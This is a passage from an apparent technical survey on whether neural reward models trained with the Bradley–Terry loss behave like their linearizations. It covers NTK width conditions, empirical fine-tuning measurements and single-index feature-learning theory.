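Chizat and colleagues give a test for laziness that uses only quantities at the start of training. For squared-error loss, it is the number

(distance from starting output to target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²,

and training is lazy if this number is far below 1. In the two-weight model with x = 1, the distance is 1, the second derivative has size 1, and the squared first derivative is w² + v². The test gives 0.005 for a start at w = v = 10 and 50 for a start at 0.1. It is a sufficient condition only, so a network that fails it may still train lazily. For the Bradley–Terry loss it is a rough guide, because the scores have no fixed target.

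Theorists like networks whose output starts at zero because this keeps the distance to the target small. Starting from w = v = 10, the slope would have to fall by 99 to reach 1, and the test would give about 0.5. Large starting weights make the derivatives large, but they usually make the starting output large too. Subtracting each response's starting score sets the starting output to zero without changing any gradient.

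When the starting output is zero, multiplying the model's output by a factor α divides the test number by α. Chizat and colleagues also divide the loss by α² to keep the speed of training comparable. They prove that over any fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the trained network differs from its linearization by an amount of the same order. The result does not assume a convex loss and covers the Bradley–Terry loss for smooth networks, but its constants can grow exponentially with training time. A companion result holds for unlimited training time but requires a strongly convex loss, whose curvature never falls below some positive level. That excludes the logistic loss, which flattens out as the score gap grows.

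In a network whose output is a fixed power of its weights, enlarging all the starting weights has the same effect as raising α. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019) show in detail how the scale of the starting weights moves a simple two-layer model from the lazy regime to one with feature learning.

Width also acts through scale. For a two-layer network that adds up the outputs of m units and multiplies the sum by 1/√m, Chizat and colleagues show that the test number falls as 1/√m, so a network 100 times as wide has a test number a tenth as large. If the multiplier is 1/m instead, the number need not shrink, and features can keep changing at any width.

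Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved the best-known result of this kind in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states it, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network converges to a fixed kernel as every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, at all times up to a bound on the training time. The limiting kernel depends on the number of layers but not on the random weights. These width results assume that training starts from random weights, so they don't cover a pretrained backbone. The test of Chizat and colleagues can in principle use any starting point, including pretrained weights, but this requires estimating the second derivative there.

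### How the logistic loss ends the lazy regime

On separable data the weights grow without limit, but the first-order expansion is accurate only while they stay close to their initial values. A model whose linearization can separate the training pairs therefore cannot keep training like a linear model forever, however large its starting scale.

The two-weight model shows how long it takes. Suppose w and v both start at 10, the learning rate is 0.001, and we subtract the starting score and train on one pair whose responses differ by 1 in x. The score gap then equals the rise in the slope.

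| Score gap | Share of the change that the expansion misses | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 14 |
| 10 | 2.4% | about 100,000 |
| 100 | 17% | more than 10⁴³ |

The expansion becomes inaccurate when the gap is comparable to the square of the starting weights. Because the gap grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, the number of steps needed to reach that point is exponential in that square. Doubling the starting weights quadruples the gap the model can reach before the expansion's relative error hits a given level, and raises the number of steps this takes to roughly its fourth power. A model that starts deep in the lazy regime will eventually depart from the expansion, but only after too many steps to matter in practice.

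The typical gap rarely becomes very large, because reward models usually train briefly and on noisy labels. If training stops when the gap is 2, the expansion misses 0.5% of the change from a start at w = v = 10, 27% from a start at 1, and 87% from a start at 0.1. Stopping early prevents growing weights from taking the model out of the lazy regime late in training. It does little to keep a model with a small starting scale in that regime, because such a model leaves while the loss is still high.

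For a reward model trained in the usual way, the starting scale relative to a gap of one or two points probably matters more to whether a linear analysis holds than the maximum-margin limit does. The theorems do not give that ratio for a pretrained language model.

### Preference guarantees for linearized networks

Several papers prove guarantees for neural preference learning by combining the lazy regime with the logistic theory. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, study an algorithm that chooses its own comparisons. In each of T rounds it receives several candidates, selects two, and observes which one a person prefers under the Bradley–Terry model. It fits a ReLU network to all the comparisons so far. With high probability, the error in the predicted score gap between any two candidates is at most

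(coverage factor) × (√d̃/γ + B√(λ/γ) + 1) + linearization error,

apart from a term for the failure probability. As before, γ is the lowest curvature of any pair, and λ is the strength of the regularization. The coverage factor has the same form as for a linear head, with gradient differences in place of feature differences.

The effective dimension d̃ here is the sum of log(1 + sⱼ/λ) over the principal directions, instead of the sum of sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ). For the earlier example with 50 strong directions and nearly 2,000 weak ones, this gives about 420 instead of 230. Verma and colleagues also compute it over all pairs of candidates in all rounds, including the pairs that nobody compared.

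The proof requires the weights to stay near their starting point θ₀, and a penalty on the squared distance from θ₀ keeps them there. At the start every score is zero, so each comparison has a loss of log 2. Training lowers the total loss, penalty included, so the penalty can never exceed the total loss at the start. After t rounds, the weights are therefore at most 2√(t/(mλ)) from θ₀, where m is the width of the network. In a wide network, the network's gradient hardly changes over that distance. The zero-gradient condition on the loss at the end of training then matches the one for logistic regression, up to small error terms. The rest of the argument about label noise is nearly the same as for fixed features.

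Bae and Lee come closer to describing actual training because they do not assume that the optimizer reaches the minimum. They run gradient descent on the network and, in parallel, on its linearized logistic loss, and bound the distance between the two sets of weights. The weights differ because the gradients drift and because the network's scores differ from the linearized ones. Both effects shrink as the width grows.

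Verma and colleagues' bound on regret, the total reward lost by not always showing the best candidate, grows as d̃√T/γ, where γ measures curvature. Bae and Lee remark that their analysis would reduce this to d̃√(T/γ) for comparisons. If reward gaps can be as large as 5, the curvature factor would fall from about 150 to 12.

These bounds are informative only if the effective dimension d̃ is small. Verma and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the regret per round cannot exceed 2 and γ is about 0.1. Over 76,300 rounds, the number of comparisons in the dataset used by Yao and colleagues, d̃ would have to be below about 58 for the original bound on regret per round to fall below 2, even ignoring constants and logarithms. For Bae and Lee's version, d̃ would have to be below about 180.

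Work on search engines has produced a similar guarantee. *Learning Neural Ranking Models Online from Implicit User Feedback* (2022) infers preferences from clicks and fits a network with the same pairwise logistic loss. It trains only on pairs that share no document, because overlapping pairs would share click noise. The expected number of misordered pairs grows as (d̃/Δ²) log²T, where Δ is the smallest distance of any preference probability from 50%. If users split 51 to 49 on even one pair, 1/Δ² is at least 10,000.

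*Scalable Exploration for Neural Online Learning to Rank with Perturbed Feedback* (Jia and Wang, 2022) replaces the explicit confidence bounds with several rankers trained on noisy copies of the clicks. The main proof gives a rate of d log²T for a linear ranker, and the tangent-kernel argument then extends the result to neural rankers. This is the most direct kind of transfer, because the linear theorem still holds with d̃ in place of d if the network is wide enough.

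*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* uses neural networks to model how a hidden state evolves and what an observer sees of it, but the reward is still a Bradley–Terry fit on features of whole trajectories. In the neural case, the analysis assumes that the networks stay close to their linearizations and adds the linearization error to the bound. This shows how that error would affect the learned reward, but it gives no reason to expect a neural reward model to stay close to its own linearization.

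### Whether real reward models meet the assumptions

The required widths are far larger than those of any network in use. Each guarantee for comparisons or clicks requires the width m to exceed a high power of the number of rounds T and of the number of layers L. The table shows the largest power of T in each condition, evaluated at T = 76,300 and omitting all other factors.

| Source | Fastest-growing term | Power of T alone | Width in experiments |
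|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | T¹⁴L²¹ | 10⁶⁸ | 50 |
| Bae and Lee | T¹⁶L²⁷ | 10⁷⁸ | 20 |
| *Learning Neural Ranking Models Online from Implicit User Feedback* | T⁷L²¹ | 10³⁴ | 100, in Jia and Wang's tests |

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from about 350 million parameters to versions built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Even if all 70 billion weights formed one square layer, that layer would be only about 265,000 units wide. A larger λ relaxes the conditions but increases the error from regularization.

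A network that fails these conditions may still be lazy, because the conditions are only sufficient and the proofs use worst-case estimates at every step. The bound of Verma and colleagues on the linearization error falls only as the inverse sixth root of the width, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes a network about 64 times as wide. The actual error could be much smaller. Still, these theorems cannot be cited as a guarantee for a reward model of realistic size.

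All these analyses also need the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel matrix to be positive. Bae and Lee point out that this holds if no two inputs are parallel, so removing exact duplicates would be enough. But preference comparisons often involve several similar responses to one prompt, and near-duplicates make the eigenvalue tiny. If the kernel is scaled so that each response has a value of 1 with itself, and two responses have a value of 0.999 with each other, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.001. One of the width conditions contains the inverse fourth power of this eigenvalue, so it becomes at least 10¹² times as demanding as it would be with an eigenvalue of 1.

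If the rewards of those two responses differ by 1, the weights must also move a distance of at least 22 to fit them, compared with 0.7 if the two gradients were perpendicular. Two responses that differ in one decisive word, such as "not", could require a move this large. The distance sets B, and Bae and Lee note that their worst-case curvature factor grows exponentially with it. If similar responses have similar rewards, B can stay moderate even when the eigenvalue is tiny, although the width condition is still hard to meet.

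Verma and colleagues suggest that their bound on score gaps could measure the accuracy of reward models in RLHF. They describe a network that takes a pretrained language model's embedding as input, which amounts to a frozen language model with a small lazy network on top. This setup is more general than a linear-head model, but it leaves out the changes in the backbone that make full fine-tuning hard to analyze.

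The experiments tested this arrangement with 50 ChatGPT responses per prompt, embeddings from the sentence encoder Sentence-BERT, and an existing reward model as the true reward. The algorithms with a nonlinear reward selected responses with higher rewards than the versions with a linear reward did. A nonlinear reward was therefore useful on these frozen embeddings, but the comparison doesn't show whether training was lazy.

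The algorithms in the experiments also differ from those in the proofs. Computing an exact coverage factor for the neural ranker requires a matrix with one row and one column per weight. With 700 input features and two layers of width 100, this matrix already has about 6.4 billion entries. The earlier ranking method keeps only the diagonal, and Jia and Wang write that it loses its theoretical guarantees as a result. Bae and Lee also keep only the diagonal.

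Verma and colleagues, like Bae and Lee, compute gradients at the current weights instead of the starting weights θ₀, and replace the penalty on distance from θ₀ with one that pulls the weights toward zero. Their neural algorithms clearly beat linear ones on rewards such as a cosine of the inputs. Because the algorithms used gradients that could change during training, feature learning may have contributed to that advantage.

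## Measurements of how linear language-model fine-tuning is

No reward model in use meets the width conditions of the theorems, but researchers can still test whether a given model trains lazily. They compare the tangent kernel before and after fine-tuning, measure how far the weights moved, or compare the model's predictions with those of its linearization. At the tolerances in use, a model can pass the first two tests and still predict quite differently from its linearization. The third test matters most here, because a linear analysis of a reward model is useful only if it gives roughly the right scores.

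### Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough tests, in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They phrased each task as a missing-word problem. For a film review, they appended "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

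They computed the kernel by taking the gradient of each label word's score with respect to the pretrained weights, then taking inner products of these gradients between examples. They then fitted a classifier on this kernel with a regularized logistic loss. For models trained with Adam, they used only the signs of the gradients, because early in training Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, however large its gradient.

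A good kernel classifier shows that the starting gradients contain enough information for the task, but fine-tuning may still work differently. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights and measured the accuracy of the result. Finally, they measured the average relative change in the kernel's entries. These are their results for four tasks with 64 examples per label and Adam:

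| Task | Accuracy before training | First-order expansion | Kernel classifier | Fine-tuned model | Kernel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 0.34 |
| CR (product reviews) | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 0.36 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 60.8% | 67.9% | 0.59 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 64.1% | 76.9% | 0.62 |

On SST-2 the expansion recovers 93% of the improvement from fine-tuning, but on SNLI it recovers only 26%. Yet both tasks fall well within the limit of 2 that Malladi and colleagues set for the fixed-kernel test. That limit is loose, since it allows a typical kernel entry to triple.

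A task counted as showing kernel behavior if it passed the fixed-kernel test, the kernel classifier reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, and the expansion recovered half of the improvement. The cut-offs were chosen by hand. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. The clearest failures were classifying questions by type, judging the polarity of short phrases, and three of the six tasks about pairs of sentences. The sentence-pair failures are not encouraging for reward models, because judging a response to a prompt is probably more like those tasks than like rating a review.

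The experiments also used less data than reward models, which typically train on tens of thousands of comparisons. With plain gradient descent, fine-tuning's advantage over the kernel classifier was larger at 512 examples per label than at 64 on ten of the 14 tasks, although often by less than a point.

Laziness also depends on the training settings. On AG News, which involves sorting news by topic, the kernel classifier nearly matched fine-tuning, but the model trained with Adam failed the expansion test. Malladi and colleagues suggest that their search for the best learning rate had led them to a large one, and that the model could have learned the task lazily with a much smaller rate.

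### Prompts and new heads

Malladi and colleagues attribute the successes to prompts. A suitable prompt makes the new task a special case of pretraining, so a good pretrained model makes only small errors at the start of fine-tuning. Small errors produce small updates, so the weights should move little. Their theorem assumes that the starting error on every example goes to zero as the pretrained model gets wider.

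The evidence for this assumption is thin. In a comparison of RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large, the average starting error fell on four of nine tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. The prompt clearly mattered, though. With 16 examples per label, removing all the added text except the blank reduced the kernel classifier's accuracy on SST-2 from 88.3% to 78.3%, but reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 89.0% to 88.1%.

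A new scalar head does not meet the theorem's condition. Malladi and colleagues point out that a randomly initialized head cannot meet it, because the starting error stays large even in an infinitely wide model. A reward model's head that starts at zero also fails, because the starting error (the probability given to the wrong choice) is 50% for every pair at any width.

Fitting the head before unfreezing the backbone reduces the error, but disagreement among labelers keeps it from going to zero. If labelers prefer one response 73% of the time, even the true reward has an average error of 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%. These errors largely cancel across pairs, so the condition may be stricter than laziness requires. If a reward model fails the condition, the theorem no longer guarantees that it trains linearly, but it may still do so.

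The experiment in the same study that most resembles reward-model training used no prompt and a new classification head, fitted on frozen features before full fine-tuning. With 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent, the kernel classifier trailed fine-tuning by 7.9 points on SST-2, compared with 0.5 when a prompt was used. On QQP, which tests whether a model can recognize paraphrased questions, the gap was 16.4 points instead of 2.8. If reward heads behave like these classification heads, fine-tuning is less linear for reward models than for prompted classifiers.

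A developer could give a reward model a prompted start by ending the input with a question about whether the response is good and initializing the head as the output weights for "yes" minus those for "no". The head would still be linear and produce a single score, but its starting scores would already reflect pretraining.

### What training the head first changes

Tomihari and Sato, in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, looked more closely at fitting the head before fine-tuning the whole model, using RoBERTa-base and 13 classification datasets. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, fitting the head on frozen features increased its norm from 0.78 to 31. Ordinary fine-tuning from a random head left the norm at 0.78.

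Features change less during fine-tuning when the head has a large norm. One gradient step changes the features in proportion to the head's norm, and those feature changes alter the scores in proportion to the norm squared. Doubling the norm therefore halves the feature change needed for a given change in score. A head fitted before fine-tuning also leaves smaller errors to correct. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger norms almost always led to smaller feature changes. With LoRA on RTE, the features moved a distance of 10.6 when fine-tuning started with a random head and 4.6 when it started with a fitted one.

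The kernel measurements suggest that a linear-head model describes the second stage poorly. Although the features move less when the head has already been fitted, nearly all of the change in the outputs comes from the backbone. On CB, another small entailment dataset, Tomihari and Sato measured the size of the backbone's contribution to the first update of the model's outputs, relative to the whole update. It was 20% with a random head and 100% with a fitted one. The backbone part of the kernel grew from 13.9 to 7,250, while the head part stayed at 51.

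The effect could be weaker in reward models. RTE has about 2,500 training examples for 768 features, so a head can fit the labels closely and grow long. The earlier example from Yao and colleagues has 37 noisy comparisons per feature, so the best-fitting head has a finite length and is probably much shorter.

Training the head first does not always increase its norm. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only the output layer of the language model Pythia-2.8B before training the rest. The layer's norm hardly changed, and the features later moved about as much as in ordinary training. This fits the idea that the head's norm matters more than the order of training. But this output layer was already pretrained, unlike the head of a new reward model.

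### Small weight changes do not guarantee matching predictions

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) reports that average weight drift stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group during fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B. Kowsher and Chen cite this to justify using gradients at the starting weights. However, small changes can compound across layers. If 32 multipliers in a chain each grow by 1.1%, their product grows by 42%, while the first-order expansion gives 35%. Kowsher and Chen use the kernel analysis to choose which token positions to train through, not as an exact description of fine-tuning.

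In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured weight changes and predictions in the same runs. They trained RoBERTa-base using LoRA with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. The table gives some of their results on SST-2. Divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearized models.

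| Penalty strength | Distance moved by weights | Divergence from linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 cut the distance by 87% but the divergence by only 20%. A divergence of 0.54 is about the same as that between a 96% prediction and a 50% one. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy. That is fair, but the models are still not very close on SST-2. The theory doesn't guarantee a closer match, since it assumes squared-error loss and its bound on the gap between the models grows with training time.

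### Kernels that change size but not direction

A kernel may grow during training and still describe that training well. According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), a language model's kernel changes size during fine-tuning, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stays above 0.99. If every entry grows by the same factor, training with small steps follows the same path as with a fixed kernel, only faster.

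Other work relies on this kind of stability. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes a relatively stable kernel, citing earlier tests on short fine-tuning runs. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each training example helps by replacing thousands of fine-tuning runs with kernel regressions. A similar method could identify harmful preference pairs if the reward model's kernel were stable enough.

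For reward models, though, a high cosine similarity can be misleading. Suppose responses A and C have features (10, 1), B and D have features (10, −1), and training swaps the features of C and D. If the kernel is the inner product of the features, the kernels before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.9999.

In the Bradley–Terry loss, however, the shared 10 cancels. Before the swap, A minus B and C minus D are both (0, 2). Their inner product is 4, so a training step that raises A relative to B also raises C relative to D. After the swap, the inner product is −4, so the same step lowers C relative to D. The cosine similarity between the pair kernels before and after the swap is zero.

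Real features can have a large shared part too. In pretrained RoBERTa-base, Tomihari and Sato found an average cosine similarity of more than 0.99 between the feature vectors of different inputs. Tomihari found 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B, so the shared part may be smaller in some models. A kernel test for a reward model should use differences between responses.

### Reinforcement learning is a different case

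*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) concludes that training is lazy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. To compare this method with supervised fine-tuning, the researchers computed kernels for 256 examples before and after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the model's MLP layers. Across models, reinforcement learning also rotated the features less than supervised fine-tuning did.

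This result concerns the model that produces the responses. A reward model learns from a fixed set of labeled comparisons, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to reinforcement learning. So reward model training may not be lazy, even if reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores is.

Tomihari's analysis of reinforcement learning also doesn't show whether the kernel stays fixed over a whole run. It recomputes the kernel at every step, so its formula for the next small update holds either way.

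### How to measure a Bradley–Terry reward model

None of these studies measured the kernel of a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The measurement would be fairly simple, because a reward model has only one output. It would need a set of held-out comparisons and a copy of the model from before training.

For each held-out pair, a researcher would compute the gradient of the score gap before and after full fine-tuning. The inner products between the gradients from before fine-tuning form one kernel over pairs, and those from after form another. The cosine similarity between the two kernels shows whether the kernel changed direction, and the ratio of their norms shows whether it changed size. Computing the head and backbone parts separately would show how much of the kernel a linear-head model leaves out.

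The main practical difficulty is storing the gradients, which take up about two terabytes for 1,000 pairs and a billion weights at two bytes per number. Randomly projecting each pair's gradient to 10,000 numbers would preserve the inner products to within about 1% of the product of the gradients' lengths, which is accurate enough for a first test.

The researcher would also train the linearized model, with the same data, optimizer and number of steps as the real run. The expansion test of Malladi and colleagues takes less compute, but it uses the final weights from the real run, so it cannot show where linear training would have ended up. Using the same optimizer for both models also avoids having to work out which kernel describes Adam.

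The two models should then score the same held-out pairs. They should be compared by the share of pairs they rank the same way and the correlation between their changes in score gap. Comparing pairwise accuracy is not enough, because two models that are each 70% accurate can agree on as few as 40% of pairs. A second full fine-tuning run with a different data order would provide a reference point, since a linearization can't be expected to match a full run more closely than another full run does.

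It would be worth repeating the test with zero, random and fitted heads, each time including a linear-head model. If the linearized model matches full fine-tuning but the linear-head model does not, bounds based on the effective dimension of the gradients could still apply, but predictions based on frozen last-layer features would not. If neither matches, predicting the trained scores requires a theory in which the features change.

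## Theory in which the representation changes during training

Higuchi and colleagues study how a small network learns the one feature that determines the reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how a reward model's loss depends on its representation, regardless of how that representation was produced. Together, the two studies examine the assumptions in fixed-feature theorems that the useful features are available and that some reward on those features fits the preferences.

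### A reward that depends on one hidden direction

Higuchi and colleagues represent a prompt and response together as a vector x of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The true reward is f(u), where u = θ·x, θ is an unknown unit vector, and the link function f is an unknown polynomial with a finite maximum. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the reward depends on x only through u. The learner receives x and a label y, which is the true reward plus bounded noise.

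Suppose that d is 100 and the link function is

f(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3).

This reward is −3 at u = 0, peaks at 6 when u is about 1.7 or −1.7, and drops to −30 at u = 3 or −3. Because f is symmetric, the best linear fit on x itself is a constant. A linear model on all products of up to four coordinates of x can represent the reward exactly, but it has about 4.6 million features, so by the d/n rule it needs millions of labels. If θ were known, a learner would only have to fit a constant and weights on u² and u⁴, so almost all of the difficulty is in finding θ.

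### Information and generative exponents

How hard it is to find θ depends on the shape of f. The Hermite polynomials

He₁ = u, He₂ = u² − 1, He₃ = u³ − 3u, He₄ = u⁴ − 6u² + 3, …

average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other when u is a standard Gaussian. Any function of u with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The information exponent of f is the lowest degree that has a nonzero weight in this sum. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that one can reach by first applying some function to the reward, such as squaring it.

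The example is f = −He₄, so its information exponent is 4. Squaring it gives

He₄² = He₈ + 16He₆ + 72He₄ + 96He₂ + 24,

which contains He₂, so the generative exponent is at most 2. It cannot be 1, because any function of an even reward is still even, and He₁ is odd. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the generative exponent is 2 for every even polynomial and 1 for every other polynomial.

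These exponents affect how many examples a neuron needs to align with θ. A neuron computes a function of w·x, where w also has length 1. If w starts in a random direction, its overlap with θ, m = w·θ, is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. With information exponent k, the average gradient pulls w toward θ with a strength of about m^(k−1), while the noise from a single example has size about 1. After T examples, the pull has added up to about T·m^(k−1) and the noise to about √T. The pull exceeds the noise once T is larger than about 1/m^(2(k−1)), which is about d^(k−1).

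For k = 4 the pull is only 0.001, and it takes about a million examples to overcome the noise. For k = 2 the pull is 0.1, and a hundred examples are enough. (For k = 1 the argument gives a single example, but estimating the d coordinates of θ takes about d examples in any case.)

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) turns this argument into a lower bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses each example once and a loss based on the correlation between prediction and label. The bound covers deep networks as well as two-layer ones. It assumes a bounded reward, and −He₄ is unbounded. However, *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier theorem that gives the same rate without that assumption. The same paper reports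 that a fixed kernel that treats all directions alike, such as the tangent kernel of a wide network with random starting weights, needs about d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q.

| Method | Growth for −He₄ | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted training | d | 10² | 10³ |
| Plain correlation-based training | d³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Fixed kernel | d⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which can be large. In 100 dimensions, the kernel has to estimate weights for about 4.4 million polynomials of degree 4, not 10⁸. So the advantage of plain SGD over the kernel may be small at d = 100, though it grows with d. Lee and colleagues also mention a smoothed version of SGD that needs only d^(k/2) examples, or 10⁴ here, and still uses only correlations with the label.

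A low exponent does not guarantee success either. Barzilai and Shamir consider the reward sin(v·x), where v has length √d, so the reward oscillates rapidly along the hidden direction. This reward has information exponent 1, but they prove that SGD on a two-layer network makes almost no progress in any number of steps polynomial in d.

### How reward weighting finds the direction

Higuchi and colleagues train a two-layer network,

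r(x) = (1/N) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where σ is here a polynomial activation function and N is the number of neurons. In the first stage they hold the output weights aⱼ fixed and train only the directions wⱼ, one example at a time. They multiply the squared error on each example by e^(y/β₁), so that examples with high rewards count for more. The temperature β₁ controls how strongly. This weighting mimics what happens later in RLHF, where the trained policy favors responses in proportion to the exponential of their reward, so that errors on high-reward responses do the most damage.

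While the network's outputs are still small, the label enters the update as

y·e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

With this link function, the y term contains only He₄ and gives the weak pull, while the y² term contains He₂ and gives the strong one. When β₁ is very large, the weighted label's average product with He₂ is close to 192/β₁. At β₁ = 5, higher terms also contribute, and numerical integration gives an average product of about 5.3.

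The reward rises as |u| goes from 0 to 1.7, which by itself would make it correlated with u². The rare inputs with |u| above 2.5 have rewards so low that they cancel this correlation exactly. Exponential weighting reduces the influence of those low rewards, so the correlation reappears.

The theorem shows that for any fixed β₁ above a threshold that does not depend on d, a constant fraction of the neurons reach a noticeable overlap with θ. For this link function, they do so after about β₁²d examples. Above the threshold, raising the temperature makes the weights more equal, which weakens the signal. Below the threshold, the proof no longer applies, and Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the network might learn mostly from a few misleading high-reward examples.

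Once the neurons have a noticeable overlap with the direction, they need about d/ε² more examples to learn a good feature, one with an overlap of 1 − ε, again ignoring constants. For an overlap of 0.9 in 100 dimensions, that is about 10⁴ more examples. The 10² in the table covers only the examples needed to find the direction roughly.

Lee and colleagues reach the lower exponent without reward weighting, by taking two gradient steps on the same batch. The first step makes the weights depend on the labels, and the second passes this label information through the derivative of the activation function, which transforms it nonlinearly. They tested data reuse with a 1,024-neuron ReLU network and the link function He₃. When trained repeatedly on the same data, the network reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. With one pass over fresh data, it had still not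 learned the direction after more than d² examples.

Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that batch reuse lowers the exponent only if the learning rate of the first step is large enough. With a small learning rate, the nonlinear terms are too weak, and the information exponent again determines how many examples are needed. The same network, with the same data and loss, can therefore need about d examples or about d³, depending on the learning rate. Fixed-feature theory has no equivalent effect, because with a convex loss the learning rate changes how quickly training reaches the best fit but not what that fit is.

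### A linear fit on learned features

In the second stage, Higuchi and colleagues freeze the directions wⱼ, draw new random biases bⱼ, and fit the output weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. They fit on fresh examples to keep the label noise independent of the features. Because the N features are now fixed, this stage is a linear model, and linear theory applies again.

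The first stage greatly reduces the number of features. According to Lee and colleagues, the number of neurons needs to grow at most as a power of log d, whereas the polynomial model has 4.6 million features. An error bound that depends on the number of features then becomes useful, although it doesn't measure how hard the features are to find.

A linear analysis may apply to the heads of *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, as long as they are trained on comparisons that were not used to train the backbone.

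Higuchi and colleagues judge the fitted reward by the policy it produces. The policy picks x with probability proportional to e^(r̂(x)/β₂) times its probability under the original policy, where r̂ is the fitted reward and β₂ a second temperature. They compare the true reward that this policy earns with that of a target policy, which uses the true reward and its own temperature β*. The gap has a part that comes from the difference between the temperatures, a part that comes from cutting off extreme inputs, and a part that comes from errors in r̂. The last part is at most

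(2M/β₂) × D × (root-mean-square error of r̂, after removing the best constant),

where M is the largest absolute value of the true reward within the cutoff. The factor D is large if the policy favors inputs that carried little weight in the second-stage fit. It plays the same role as the coverage factor in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. Removing a constant is harmless because adding one to every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

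For −He₄, whose peaks are ordinary quadratic ones, the bound on the learning part is proportional to

D × [ β₂^(−1.75) (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1.375) T^(−1/4) ],

where T is the number of examples in the second stage. Halving the temperature multiplies the approximation part by 3.4 and the sampling part by 2.6, even if D stays the same. Offsetting the increase in the sampling part alone takes about 45 times as many examples. So a very low temperature can make the guarantee worse even when the target policy has a very low temperature too, and the best choice of β₂ depends on how much data there is.

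At the rate T^(−1/4), halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in the linear bound of Zhu and colleagues. The slow rate probably comes partly from the proof, which uses Markov's inequality, a crude tool for bounding rare errors.

These numbers assume that the weights in the ridge fit come from the observed labels. Higuchi and colleagues also analyze weights computed from a frozen proxy reward, which they consider closer to practice. With these weights, the powers of 1/β₂ grow with the number of dimensions that θ and the neurons' directions span together. For ten dimensions, the powers are 6 for the approximation part and 3.5 for the sampling part. If the proxy gives very high scores to a narrow region, most of the weight in the fit falls there, and errors elsewhere can grow. They see this as one statistical cause of overoptimization. Their result is an upper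 bound, so a poor proxy can weaken the guarantee without necessarily making the policy worse.

### From noisy ratings to pairwise choices

This analysis uses noisy scalar rewards as labels and squared error as the loss, whereas a standard reward model learns from choices between two responses. The difference affects the mechanism because any function of a two-valued label is linear in that label, so reweighting examples by which response won cannot create the nonlinear terms that lower the exponent.

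But Bradley–Terry choices already involve a nonlinear transformation, the logistic function. If a labeler compares x with an independent input x′, the probability that x wins, averaged over x′, is an S-shaped function of x's reward. Inputs with rewards of −30 and −15 have almost the same probability of winning, since both lose to nearly every other input. This reduces the influence of very low rewards, much as exponential weighting does. For −He₄, numerical integration gives a correlation of about 0.25 between winning and u², although the reward itself is uncorrelated with u². The choices therefore have information exponent 2 without any reweighting.

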